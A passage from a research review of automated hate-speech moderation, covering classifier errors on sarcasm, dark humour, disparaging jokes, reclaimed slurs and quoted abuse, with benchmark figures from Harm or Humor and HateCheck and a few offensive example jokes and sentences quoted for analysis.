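On sarcastic entries, the encoders miss most of the hate, with recall falling from 0.66–0.82 to 0.29–0.40. The language models flag most of the harmless mockery as hate. GPT-4.1 keeps a recall of 0.82, but its precision drops from 0.83 to 0.57 and its false-positive rate doubles, while that of BERTurk trained on SU-HS hardly changes.

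On sarcastic entries, GPT-4.1 has an F1 of 0.67 and Llama 0.62, against 0.48 for the best encoders. This does not show that the language models handle sarcasm better, because a system that flagged every sarcastic entry would score 0.64, slightly above Llama and slightly below GPT-4.1.

A fairer comparison uses the gap between the share of hateful entries a system flags and the share of harmless entries it flags. For all six systems, this gap shrinks by more than half from plain to sarcastic entries. It falls from 73 percentage points to 27 for GPT-4.1, and from 64 to 23 for BERTurk trained on SU-HS. XLM-RoBERTa trained on Mayda has the smallest gap on sarcastic entries, about 5 points, which is close to guessing. The systems differ mainly in how they handle entries they can't classify reliably, which the encoders tend to pass and the language models tend to flag.

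These errors are too consistent across models to be borderline cases that another training run would fix. All four encoder set-ups missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, and all 20 trained models missed 23 of those. Both language models wrongly flagged the same 46 harmless entries.

The test has only about 100 entries in each sarcastic group, so the margin of error on GPT-4.1's recall or false-positive rate is eight or nine points either way. That is too wide to rank similar systems reliably, but the doubling of GPT-4.1's false positives is well outside it. The test covers one language and three kinds of target. Its entries also come from threads that already attract hostility towards a group, so the 55% false-positive rate probably means that GPT-4.1 will flag about half of the harmless sarcasm in such threads, not half of all harmless sarcasm. Those threads are, however,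 the ones that most need moderating. If 1,000 sarcastic entries in them included 50 hateful ones, the same rates would produce 41 correct flags and about 523 false ones.

### Why the systems fail in opposite directions

In Metin and Keküllüoğlu's error analysis, the encoders tended to miss mock praise and implied threats, while the language models tended to flag sarcastic political comment and criticism. The experiment was not designed to separate the causes, so any explanation of these patterns is conjecture.

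The training data is the most likely explanation for the encoders' results. The two datasets supplied roughly 9,000 and 11,000 labelled examples, and if few of the hateful ones were sarcastic, a model could fit them well by learning which words go with hate. Counting the sarcastic posts in both datasets would test this. The models trained on Mayda also wrongly flagged more sarcastic entries than plain ones, possibly because Metin and Keküllüoğlu removed the dataset's separate "offensive" class to get a yes-or-no task. That took away the examples of rude text that isn't hateful, which a model would need to learn to tell the two apart.

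General language models were trained on far more sarcasm and seem to detect contempt well, but they seem bad at checking whom it is aimed at. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports a similar tendency outside sarcasm. When asked about surface expression, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language as unsafe.

The prompt may have caused some of the errors. It defined hate speech as an attack on "a person or group" because of identity, while the annotators counted only attacks on groups. A model that followed the prompt could therefore be marked wrong for flagging an attack on one politician's ethnicity. This mismatch can't explain many of the errors, because plain political criticism isn't hate speech under the prompt's definition either. Hostile titles could also cause errors if a model flagged the title and ignored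 the entry, but GPT-4.1 flagged only 26% of the harmless plain entries, which came from the same kind of thread.

People also find it hard to distinguish contempt for a group from criticism. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets and mark how the implicitly hateful ones conveyed hostility. Agreement on the sarcastic or figurative category was only 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, which is interpreted like alpha. The annotators disagreed over whether figurative remarks were hateful or just critical.

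Work in Spanish suggests that architecture does not explain why the Turkish encoders missed sarcasm while the language models flagged it too readily. *Nuanced Toxicity Detection in Spanish* (Mármol-Romero, Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues, 2026) sorted 4,011 comments from 16 news sites into non-toxic, slightly toxic and toxic. Sarcastic, ironic and mocking comments without constructive criticism went into the slightly toxic class, which became the largest, with 42% of the comments. For a simpler test that merged the two toxic classes, the published scores imply that an untuned Llama-3.1-8B, given five examples, caught about 37% of the toxic comments and flagged 7% of the non-toxic ones. After training on the Spanish labels, the same model caught about 91% and flagged 36%.

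In Spanish, the untuned language model missed toxic text, and training made it flag more, probably because the Spanish labels count sarcasm as mildly toxic and the model learned to do the same. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is loose, because toxicity is a broader category than hate and an 8-billion-parameter model is much weaker. Still, the same architecture produced both kinds of error, one before training on the Spanish labels and the other after. When choosing a classifier for sarcastic text, it therefore makes sense to check how its training data treated sarcasm before considering the type of model.

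The Spanish models did much worse when all three classes were kept apart. The best had an F1 of 0.69 for slightly toxic comments and 0.48 for toxic ones. Mármol-Romero and colleagues identify the slightly toxic class, which includes sarcastic comments, as the main bottleneck. When they removed it, a small Spanish encoder's F1 on toxic comments rose from 0.45 to 0.70, though some of that rise comes from having one fewer class to choose from. The slightly toxic class also includes frustrated comments that aren't sarcastic, so none of these scores measures performance on sarcasm alone.

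### Sarcasm in ordinary streams, and newer models

In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues published the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of about 21,500 tweets, to measure how well classifiers handled hate expressed without slurs. Irony was one of its categories, and the classifiers of the time often missed this sort of covert hostility.

Comments that were not selected for sarcasm give a better idea of how much the problem matters in practice. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three language models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that attracted heavy abuse. GPT-4.1 caught 84% of the harmful comments and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the rest, a far lower false-positive rate than on harmless Turkish sarcasm. The model does well on ordinary text, and most YouTube comments are not sarcastic remarks about ethnic groups.

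Its errors look familiar, though. It missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude 3 Opus missed "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman comics. GPT-4.1 made the opposite error when it flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the annotators considered ordinary criticism. Muminovic chose these examples after manually reviewing 200 disagreements and does not count how many involved sarcasm, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

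In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's labels with human ones on 766 Reddit posts about AI, using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The model missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts. Ten of the 24 used sarcasm or mild derision towards a person or group, the most common type of miss, and these lowered the model's recall by nine percentage points. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many sarcastic toxic posts the model caught, so its recall on sarcasm could be anything from poor to quite good. The model also wrongly flagged 32 posts as toxic, 7 of which were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks about the author.

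GPT-5-mini, an earlier model from the same company, caught 98% of the toxic posts with the same instructions, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic. So even closely related models can classify the same ambiguous text differently.

GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B were already old when Metin and Keküllüoğlu used them. Stronger models may well be better at understanding what a sarcastic writer means. It is harder to predict whether they would also flag harmless mockery less often, because that depends on a model's threshold for flagging text as well as on how much it understands.

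### Training on sarcasm first

If a classifier misses sarcastic hate because its training data contains too little sarcasm, adding more might help. In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) tried this with a small classifier based on BERT. They trained it first on about 104,000 Reddit comments labelled for sarcasm, then on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and finally on ETHOS, a set of 998 comments labelled for hate.

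The main result is on ETHOS, where recall rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and F1 from 0.76 to 0.82. But the model without sarcasm training was trained only on ETHOS, while the improved model was also trained on about 21,000 tweets labelled for hate. The gain therefore reflects both the sarcasm data and the tweets, and the experiment doesn't show how much the sarcasm data contributed.

Cabrera and colleagues' test on the Implicit Hate Corpus is cleaner, and it shows a smaller gain. Sarcasm training raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.70 on explicit and implicit hate together. On implicit hate alone, which is closest to the problem here, precision rose by 8.8 points and recall fell by 7.4. They report an unchanged F1 of 0.596, but their precision and recall figures give an F1 of about 0.62.

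The area under the ROC curve is more informative, and it rose only from 0.694 to 0.699. The classifier had barely improved at ranking hateful text above harmless text, and had mainly become less likely to flag anything. An operator can get much the same effect simply by raising the threshold. Flagging less is also the wrong change for a platform whose encoder already misses most sarcastic hate.

### Supplying the conversation

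Both sarcastic examples from Ekşi Sözlük depend on their titles. Without them, the beach comment reads as a plea for kindness and the taxi comment as nonsense. It seems clear that a classifier should receive the thread as well as the post. Muminovic recommends this, as do Mármol-Romero and colleagues, after both studies tested comments in isolation.

The argument for providing context is stronger than the evidence that it helps. Every system in SarcasTraps received the title and still failed. No system was run without titles, so the results don't show how much the titles helped, or whether they did harm. An earlier project by Metin and colleagues on the same site found that title-level context improved sarcasm detection, but detecting hate in sarcasm is a different task.

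*The Register Gap* (2026), a paper on Nigerian public discourse, cites work with a larger figure, in which prompts that included retrieved background information improved sarcasm detection by up to 9.87% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. That is the best result, not the typical one, and it again concerns only recognising sarcasm. The paper also notes that in Nigeria a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. A model has to know this beforehand, because the thread doesn't contain that information.

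*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators call more texts toxic when they see the context, so context also changes which labels are correct. If a platform adds threads to the classifier's input but keeps labels from people who saw only single comments, it will penalise some correct judgements, so it needs new labels too. It should also check that a hostile thread does not raise the scores of harmless replies, including those that mock the hostility.

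### Stating the intended meaning first

Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators worked out what a sarcastic entry meant before deciding whether it was hateful. Their language models had no instruction to do this. The required output format put the yes-or-no label before a short reason, and because a language model generates text in order, the reason could not affect the label. Asking the models to state the intended claim and then judge it would be closer to what the annotators did, and would add a few words of output per comment.

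Two related training methods have shown gains, but their results do not show the effect on sarcasm alone. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, trained encoders to represent a hateful post similarly to a written statement of what it implies. The resulting classifiers often did better on datasets they had not been trained on, which suggests that they relied less on the vocabulary of a single dataset. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, gave language models a list of six strategies for encoding hate, which improved the detection of implicit hate in Chinese and English.

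*The Register Gap* cites a benchmark on which step-by-step prompting could make sarcasm detection worse. The proposed explanation is that people grasp sarcasm as a whole rather than deduce it. However, the benchmark tested GPT-4, and asking for a one-sentence paraphrase is narrower than asking for step-by-step reasoning, so the paraphrase request is still worth testing.

The greater risk is that a model will infer a hostile meaning that the writer never intended. Asked what the taxi comment really means, it could answer that the writer wants to distract from Jewish power, and then flag its own paraphrase. This would aggravate the more serious of the two problems with a model like GPT-4.1, which already flags more than half of such entries. A trial that measured only recall on sarcastic hate would not detect this error, so any trial has to include harmless sarcasm on the same topics.

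Writing more detailed rules into the prompt is a simpler change that may do more to reduce over-flagging. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, every model flagged fewer posts when given detailed rules than when given only label descriptions. The test was not about sarcasm, but the SarcasTraps prompt was a one-sentence definition and could easily have added that mockery of a politician, a government or a conspiracy theory is not hate speech unless it also demeans a group.

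## Dark humour and harmful jokes

A joke about a conspiracy theory can look like an attack on the people the theory accuses. Jokes about death, illness, sex and disaster cause similar confusion. A classifier that reacts to those subjects will flag harmless jokes, and it may miss a cheerful joke whose point is that some group is stupid or servile.

### Subject and target

Dark humour is humour about a taboo or painful subject. *D-HUMOR* (Kasu, Rehman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with clean humour, which sticks to topics everyone can laugh at. Psychologists use the term disparagement humour for humour that gets its laugh by belittling someone. *Jokes Are No Laughing Matter* (Pound, 2011) quotes a definition that refers to "the denigration, derogation, or belittlement of a given target". A joke can be dark, disparaging, both or neither, because darkness depends on its subject and disparagement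 on its target.

Three jokes show the difference:

- A cancer patient jokes that chemo is a wonderful diet.
- "A funeral is the only party where the host is sure to be late."
- NASA has never sent a woman to the moon because it doesn't need cleaning yet.

The first two are invented. The third is one that the psychologist Thomas Ford discusses in an article for The Conversation.

The chemotherapy joke is dark but, coming from a patient, belittles nobody else. The funeral joke is also dark and has no target. Someone who buried a parent last week may find it painful, but a serious post about funerals could have the same effect. The NASA joke belittles women without being dark. The moon and cleaning aren't taboo subjects, and the joke contains no rude words, but it only works if the audience recognises the idea that women exist to clean.

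Dark humour is harder to distinguish from a harmful joke when the joke has both a painful subject and a possible victim. The target of a joke about a famine may be the horror of it or the people starving, and the wording doesn't always make clear which.

### Does joking remove the harm?

Defenders of the NASA joke can argue that whoever tells it is not claiming that women belong in the kitchen, and that listeners know jokes exaggerate, so nobody comes away believing anything new. On this view, a rule against demeaning claims should not apply to the joke. A platform that agreed could run a humour detector beside its toxicity classifier and lower the score of anything that looked like a joke.

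Research partly supports the argument. Ford, Richardson and Petit (2015), in *Disparagement humor and prejudice*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that hearing disparaging jokes does not seem to make people dislike the targeted group more. The argument would be a good one if creating prejudice were the only harm such jokes could do.

Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, proposed a different route to harm, which they call prejudiced norm theory. It has three steps:

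1. A joke invites its audience to stop judging the content seriously.
2. If people accept the invitation, they take it as a sign that those present tolerate prejudice against the group.
3. People who were already prejudiced, and had been hiding it for fear of criticism, now feel free to act on it.

The joke releases prejudice that was already there, so a listener with none to release should be unaffected.

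Ford describes several experiments consistent with this. In one, men who scored high on hostile sexism (antagonism towards women) watched either sexist or neutral comedy sketches and then recommended budget cuts for student organisations. Those who saw the sexist sketches recommended larger cuts to a women's organisation. In other studies, such men were more tolerant of harassment at work after reading sexist jokes.

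The effect also depended on the target. Jokes about Muslims and gay men increased discrimination against them, but jokes about terrorists and racists did not, presumably because people already feel free to be hostile to those groups. *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* similarly reports that people in Santiago, Chile, judged prejudice against gay men more acceptable after reading jokes that disparaged them.

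The most alarming finding in this literature did not replicate. In 2013, Thomae and Viki reported that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism say they were more willing to commit rape in hypothetical scenarios. In *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (2023), McLatchie and Thomae repeated the experiment twice, with 530 men in total, and found no such increase. They had fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. When the original data were included, the results were about 25 times more likely if the jokes had no effect than if they had the effect first reported. The replications did not test the milder claims about budgets and tolerance of harassment, which also need replication attempts.

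People can also tell jokes to undermine prejudice, but their audience may not take them that way. Ford cites 1970s research on the American comedy *All in the Family*, whose main character is a bigot. Viewers low in prejudice thought the programme mocked him, while viewers high in prejudice enjoyed it for mocking the people he insulted.

All of these experiments concern bystanders. A woman who finds the NASA joke under her own graduation photo can be hurt even if the joke asserts nothing and nobody else's behaviour changes. The fact that a disparaging comment is a joke is therefore a weak reason to lower its toxicity score, even though the evidence against such jokes is weaker than those who cite it suggest.

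None of the evidence is about dark humour without a target. In the rape study, the experimenters used a joke about a disfiguring disease, in which a leper couldn't take his foot off the accelerator, as one of the harmless "non-sexist" controls.

### The Harm or Humor test

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest recent test of whether models can separate harmful jokes from safe ones. The test includes 3,000 text jokes, 2,000 in English and 1,000 in Arabic, as well as memes and videos. Seven volunteers labelled every item by majority vote. They first chose between safe and harmful, then divided the harmful jokes into explicit ones, whose profanity or graphic content is immediately obvious, and implicit ones, whose harmful meaning the reader has to work out. Of the English text jokes, 917 are safe, 802 are implicit and 281 are explicit.

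GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy on the English text, at 90.3%. It caught 87.9% of the implicit harm in the English text and 71.9% in the Arabic text.

Sharshar and colleagues report recall for each kind of harm because they consider a missed harmful joke the more serious error. They do not report false-positive rates, but the class counts are enough to work them out. If $A$ is accuracy over $N$ jokes, $r_i$ and $r_e$ are recall on the $n_i$ implicit and $n_e$ explicit jokes, and $n_s$ is the number of safe jokes, then

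$$\text{false-positive rate}=1-\frac{A N-r_i n_i-r_e n_e}{n_s}$$

GPT-5.2 classified 1,806 of the 2,000 English jokes correctly. Of those, 705 were implicit and 254 explicit, which leaves 847 safe ones. It therefore flagged the other 70 of the 917 safe jokes, or 8%. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model, English text | Accuracy | Recall, implicit | Recall, explicit | False positives |
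|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.0% | 82.8% | 95.7% | 19% |
| ALLaM-7B | 74.6% | 88.0% | 98.6% | 44% |
| Jais-13B | 58.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% | 68% |
| Flagging every joke | 54.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ALLaM-7B, a small model specialised in Arabic, matches GPT-5.2's recall on implicit harm and beats it on explicit harm. But it also flags 408 safe jokes, compared with 70 for GPT-5.2. Much of its recall comes from flagging too readily, so recall alone makes it look like a better moderator than it is. Jais-13B, another Arabic specialist, flags about four-fifths of the harmful jokes and two-thirds of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging at random.

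The gap would be more obvious on a site where harmful jokes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 jokes were harmful, with the same mix of implicit and explicit harm, GPT-5.2 would correctly flag about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 72 harmless jokes. ALLaM-7B would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag more than 420. Gemini 3 Pro would correctly flag only 32 and wrongly flag about 8.

In Arabic, ALLaM-7B has the highest recall of any model on implicit harm, at 92%, but its false-positive rate is 76%. Its accuracy of 55.8% is about one point above what it would get by labelling every joke safe. GPT-5.2's false-positive rate rises to 12% in Arabic, while its recall on implicit harm falls. A change of threshold could not explain both shifts, because it would move the two rates in the same direction. GPT-5.2 separates harmful from safe jokes less well in Arabic, perhaps because the jokes draw on dialects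 and references it handles less well.

### Memes, and a change of question

GPT-5.2's recall on English memes was only 49.7% for implicit harm, against 88.5% for explicit harm. Memes are harder because the joke often comes from the clash between a picture and its caption. Sharshar and colleagues also used different prompts for text and memes. For text, they asked whether a joke contained anything sensitive, offensive, inappropriate or harmful. For memes, they listed particular harms, including hate, graphic violence, sexual content and intent to demean. A meme on a sensitive subject with none of the listed harms could therefore be labelled harmful but not count as harmful under the prompt.

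The narrower prompt may explain some of the missed memes, but it should also have reduced false positives. Instead, the false-positive rate rose to 14%, so the memes themselves must have been harder for GPT-5.2 to classify.

A weaker model's results can depend heavily on the question. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that reads images, caught none of the harmful English memes. Its accuracy of 61.8% equals the share of memes that were safe. Kasu and colleagues had earlier tested a model from the same family on whether the memes in their own collection, D-HUMOR, were dark humour. Its accuracy was 45.3%, exactly the share of test memes that were dark, which implies that it labelled every meme dark. Nearly all of the English memes in Harm or Humor come from D-HUMOR, so models of one family labelled everything dark and nothing harmful on largely the same material. Neither result gave any information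 about a particular meme.

### Two rules for one label

The meaning of the scores in Harm or Humor depends on the labels, which Sharshar and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme "to demean or target any person", which limits the label to dark humour that is also disparaging. The annotation guideline covers dark humour in general. Under it, a joke is harmful if it includes sexual, violent, racial, disability-related, religious or historical themes "capable of causing discomfort", and safe only if it is "strictly devoid" of them.

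The two rules treat the three jokes differently:

| Joke | Must demean someone | Any sensitive theme |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | Safe | Harmful, if illness counts as disability-related |
| Funeral | Safe | Harmful, if death counts alongside violence |
| NASA | Harmful, if sexism counts as a sensitive theme | Safe on a literal reading, since the list does not mention sexism |

An annotator following the guideline could therefore penalise both harmless jokes and pass the contemptuous one. The seven volunteers probably used common sense about sexism, but the published examples suggest that they took the theme rule seriously, even for jokes that demean no one. In one joke, the answer to what you get if you cross human and goat DNA is "Thrown out of the zoo." The annotators labelled it harmful because it hints at bestiality. They considered another, a pun about a penis having its ups and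 downs, unsuitable for a general audience.

GPT-5.2 labelled both jokes harmless, explaining that the pun does not demean any group. The benchmark counts both labels as errors, although they are correct under the rule in the main text. The model made a clearer mistake when it flagged "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes" as body-shaming.

This makes some of the table's figures hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro missed more explicit harm than implicit harm, which is odd because it can recognise swear words. The result makes sense if many of the "explicit" jokes are merely crude and the model doesn't classify crudeness as harmful. Sharshar and colleagues find it more permissive than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A platform may want to keep some of the 398 jokes labelled harmful that Gemini 3 Pro missed, but only relabelling them under the narrower rule would show how many. Relabelling is also needed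 to compare newer models fairly, since a better understanding of jokes will not raise a model's score if it applies a different definition of harm from the annotators'.

The annotators agreed very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 on text, compared with 0.57 for the toxicity labels that Pachinger and colleagues collected. A rule based on theme would help produce such agreement, as would a rule against every swear word. All seven annotators were native Arabic speakers, and five lived in the Middle East and North Africa. A panel in another region might judge sexual innuendo differently.

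### What each rule would teach a classifier

Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 jokes about cancer, of which 300 demean patients. The theme rule labels all 1,000 as harmful, so the model does best by giving every cancer joke a score near 1. It can do this without learning whom a joke targets, and the safe class contains no cancer jokes to correct it. On a patients' forum, it would flag the chemotherapy joke and much of the other humour.

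If only jokes that demean patients count as harmful, 300 of the 1,000 jokes are harmful and 700 are safe. A model that can tell them apart will give the chemotherapy joke a score near 0. A model that can't will give every joke a score of about 0.3, the share that raters called harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the second model would flag none of the jokes, so it would correctly pass the 700 safe ones but miss all 300 harmful ones.

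The theme rule is still reasonable for some purposes. A children's app may want no jokes about sex or death, whether or not they demean anyone. A score based on this rule would measure suitability for children, so a platform for adults should not treat it as a measure of harm.

Separate labels for a joke's subject and its target would serve both kinds of platform. D-HUMOR only partly provides them. Three students labelled its 4,379 Reddit memes for whether they were dark, for their target and for their intensity. But the "target" can be a group or a topic, and the options include "mental health" and "violence or death". A depressed person's joke about staying in bed and a joke mocking depressed people could both be labelled "mental health". Intensity doesn't separate them either, because it measures how explicit a meme is. Another label would be needed to record whether the meme belittles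 someone other than the person posting it.

Dark humour is difficult to detect. Kasu and colleagues' best system reached 75.0% accuracy, while labelling every test meme as not dark humour would have scored 54.7%. The system combined the caption, the image and a language model's written explanation of the joke. Without the explanation, its macro-F1 for identifying the target fell from 60.5% to 35.1%, while its weighted F1 for detecting dark humour fell only from 74.1% to 67.3%. Explaining the joke seems to help most with identifying its target, which matters more for moderation than detecting dark humour. The system could not identify contemptuous jokes, because the memes were not labelled for contempt.

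### Are offensive jokes funnier?

If people find offensive jokes funnier, a platform that promotes popular humour will also promote abuse. HaHackathon, a research competition, was the first to combine humour detection with offence detection. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes its dataset of 8,000 tweets and 2,000 short jokes. Twenty Americans aged 18 to 70 rated each text for humour and offence. All 2,000 jokes contained a word associated with a common target of hate speech, such as "fat" or "Muslim". Half of the jokes mocked the target and half only mentioned it, to prevent systems from learning that the word alone signalled offence.

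The systems still had trouble with this distinction. In one joke, the question is why black people eat fried chicken and the answer is that it tastes good. The question leads readers to expect a racist punchline, but the joke doesn't deliver one. The annotators did not find it very offensive, but the ten best systems predicted that they would. Many ironic jokes like this were among the texts whose offence ratings these systems predicted worst.

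Humour and offence ratings had a correlation of −0.16 across all the data, −0.42 for the short jokes and close to zero for the tweets. So people found offensive jokes less funny on average, though they disagreed widely about what was funny (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12). They agreed more about what was offensive (0.52).

Average ratings can also hide the fact that a joke amuses one part of an audience and offends another. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, broke the ratings down by age and gender. Men's humour ratings had almost no link to how offensive they found a joke in general, but they rated jokes that offended them personally as less funny. Women gave lower humour ratings to jokes that were offensive in either sense, and this link grew stronger with age.

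More recent work with language models suggests the opposite. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to write punchlines for 10,000 joke set-ups. Other models then scored the jokes for humour, stereotypes and toxicity. The headline finding is that stereotyped or toxic jokes gained 10% to 21% in mean humour score, but the upper end comes from individual models. The average rise across all six was only 6% or 7%.

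Models, not people, rated those jokes for both humour and toxicity. The humour score came from a model trained to predict upvotes on Reddit's joke forum, so it reflects that community's taste, or the model's estimate of it. The toxicity labels are just as uncertain. A specialised toxicity classifier labelled 71% of the jokes toxic, while a general language model labelled 35% of the same jokes toxic. Any claim about how toxicity affects humour therefore depends heavily on which of these two models is more accurate.

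Dogra and colleagues did use human judgements in a smaller check on satirical headlines written by three other models. The published percentages imply that 25 of the 117 headlines people found funny (21%) contained stereotypes, compared with 21 of the 158 they did not find funny (13%). With so few headlines, that difference could be due to chance. Toxicity showed no consistent pattern, but the toxicity rater could hardly have detected one, since it had labelled more than 80% of the original, serious headlines toxic.

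The human ratings and the model scores are for different jokes, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they give no reason to assume that a humour model trained on upvotes rates jokes as its audience would. If a platform uses such a model to rank jokes or exempt them from moderation, it may favour stereotyped jokes that many of its users would find offensive and unfunny.

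## Insults, swearing, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

Classifiers tend to score posts too high when they contain an insult, a swear word or a slur but demean nobody, such as the affectionate birthday greeting. This happens because most of the offensive words in their training data come from attacks. The NASA joke is the opposite case, since it demeans women without using a rude word.

### Five uses of one word

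"Nerd" is a mild insult that some people now apply to themselves with pride. Suppose someone posts the comment "Typical nerd." It could have any of five uses:

| Use | Where the comment appears | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A stranger writes it under a schoolboy's video about beetles | Whether the two know each other, and how the boy reacts |
| Friendly banter | The boy's best friend writes it under the same video | Their earlier exchanges |
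| Reclaimed use | A programmer captions a photo of her own colour-coded holiday plan | Whom the word refers to, and whether she counts herself as a nerd |
| Quotation or reporting | A pupil answers a teacher who asked what a classmate had said | The teacher's question |
| Counterspeech (a reply that challenges abuse) | Commenters mock a girl for liking chemistry, and someone replies with a photo of a Nobel laureate | The earlier mockery and the photo |

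A classifier cannot distinguish the five uses using only the two words, but most real posts contain more clues. "Proud nerd here" is almost certainly reclaimed, and "stop calling him a nerd" is counterspeech. Quotation and counterspeech usually leave some trace in the post or the thread, but recognising banter and reclaimed use often requires knowing who the people are.

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Quoting an offensive word mentions it, and so does most counterspeech. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish the two, using hateful statements paired with experts' replies to them. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hate speech and GPT-4 flagged 9%. When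 the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, it misclassified 20% of the replies as use. The margins of error on these rates are five to nine percentage points.

Across hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies whose mentions it had mistaken for use, and 5% of the others. The two errors may occur together partly because some replies are hard to classify on both counts. But prompts that explained the distinction also reduced the wrong flags, which suggests that confusing use with mention causes some of them.

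A platform can't exempt all quoted abuse, because quoting abuse can also spread it, as in "I'm only quoting my grandfather, but he always said they were vermin."

### HateCheck

Researchers used to evaluate hate-speech classifiers mainly on held-out texts from the dataset used for training. A classifier that had learned to treat slurs as hateful could do well on such a test, because the test texts had the same biases as the training texts. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) brought functional testing to hate-speech detection, a method from software engineering that tests one ability at a time.

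HateCheck tests classifiers with minimal contrasts, which are pairs of texts that differ as little as possible but need opposite labels, such as the hateful "I hate immigrants" and the harmless "I love immigrants". If a classifier flags both, it must be reacting to something they share, such as the word "immigrants". The suite has 3,728 short texts in 29 tests, 18 for hateful content and 11 for harmless content. Many of the texts come from templates that name each of seven groups in turn.

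Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse in order to call it out. Five annotators checked each text, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label. They left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. They also left out anything that needs context beyond the text, which rules out most banter.

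They tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The published accuracies give the share of texts that each service flagged as hateful:

| Hateful text, and its harmless contrast | Perspective: hateful | Perspective: harmless | SiftNinja: hateful | SiftNinja: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing, and swearing alone | 100% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
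| Slurs as attacks, and reclaimed slurs | 66% | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| Calling a group scum, and quoting such abuse to condemn it | 99% | 84% | 10% | 20% |
| "I hate" a group, and "I love" a group | 99% | 46% | 8% | 0% |

Both services flagged a larger share of reclaimed slurs than of hateful ones. Neither could separate the two uses, but the two tests contain different mixes of slurs, so the result doesn't mean that reclaiming a slur raises its score. SiftNinja classified 87% of all the harmless texts correctly, but it flagged very few texts of any kind. It still flagged texts that condemned abuse twice as often as it flagged the abuse.

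Perspective's excellent result on swearing depends on the researchers' use of its "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5. They chose that score because it comes closest to measuring hate speech. General toxicity scores react far more to swearing. In documentation quoted by Hartmann and colleagues in their paper on Perspective's closure, Detoxify's makers warn that swearing scores as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. They also warn of bias against vulnerable minorities.

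### What newer models get wrong

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. It dropped reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. The multilingual tests therefore don't measure how well a classifier handles reclaimed slurs.

Moving from small classifiers to language models did not immediately solve the problem with quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck with several definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors. On counterspeech that quotes hate, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Llama-3 did much better on harmless swearing, with an error rate of only 6%.

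The latest results are much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck's English suite on four current models from Chinese developers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts, was above 95% for all four. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made a noticeable number of errors on quoted abuse, but it still classified 84% of those texts correctly, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020. HateCheck's texts have been public for years and may have been in the newer models' training data, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the test.

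All four models misclassified the same 26 texts, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels this abuse harmless only because it isn't hate speech. A platform that bans all personal abuse would want it flagged, but flagging it would inflate a researcher's count of hate speech.

Hy4 Preview also missed about 30 of 325 hateful statements about women (9%), compared with about 1% of the same statements about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. DeepSeek Flash had a smaller gap, of 4.4 percentage points. Wang and Song added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but neither gap changed by a statistically significant amount. In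 2020, Röttger and colleagues found that one of their BERT classifiers was much less accurate on texts about women.

### Identity words and dialect

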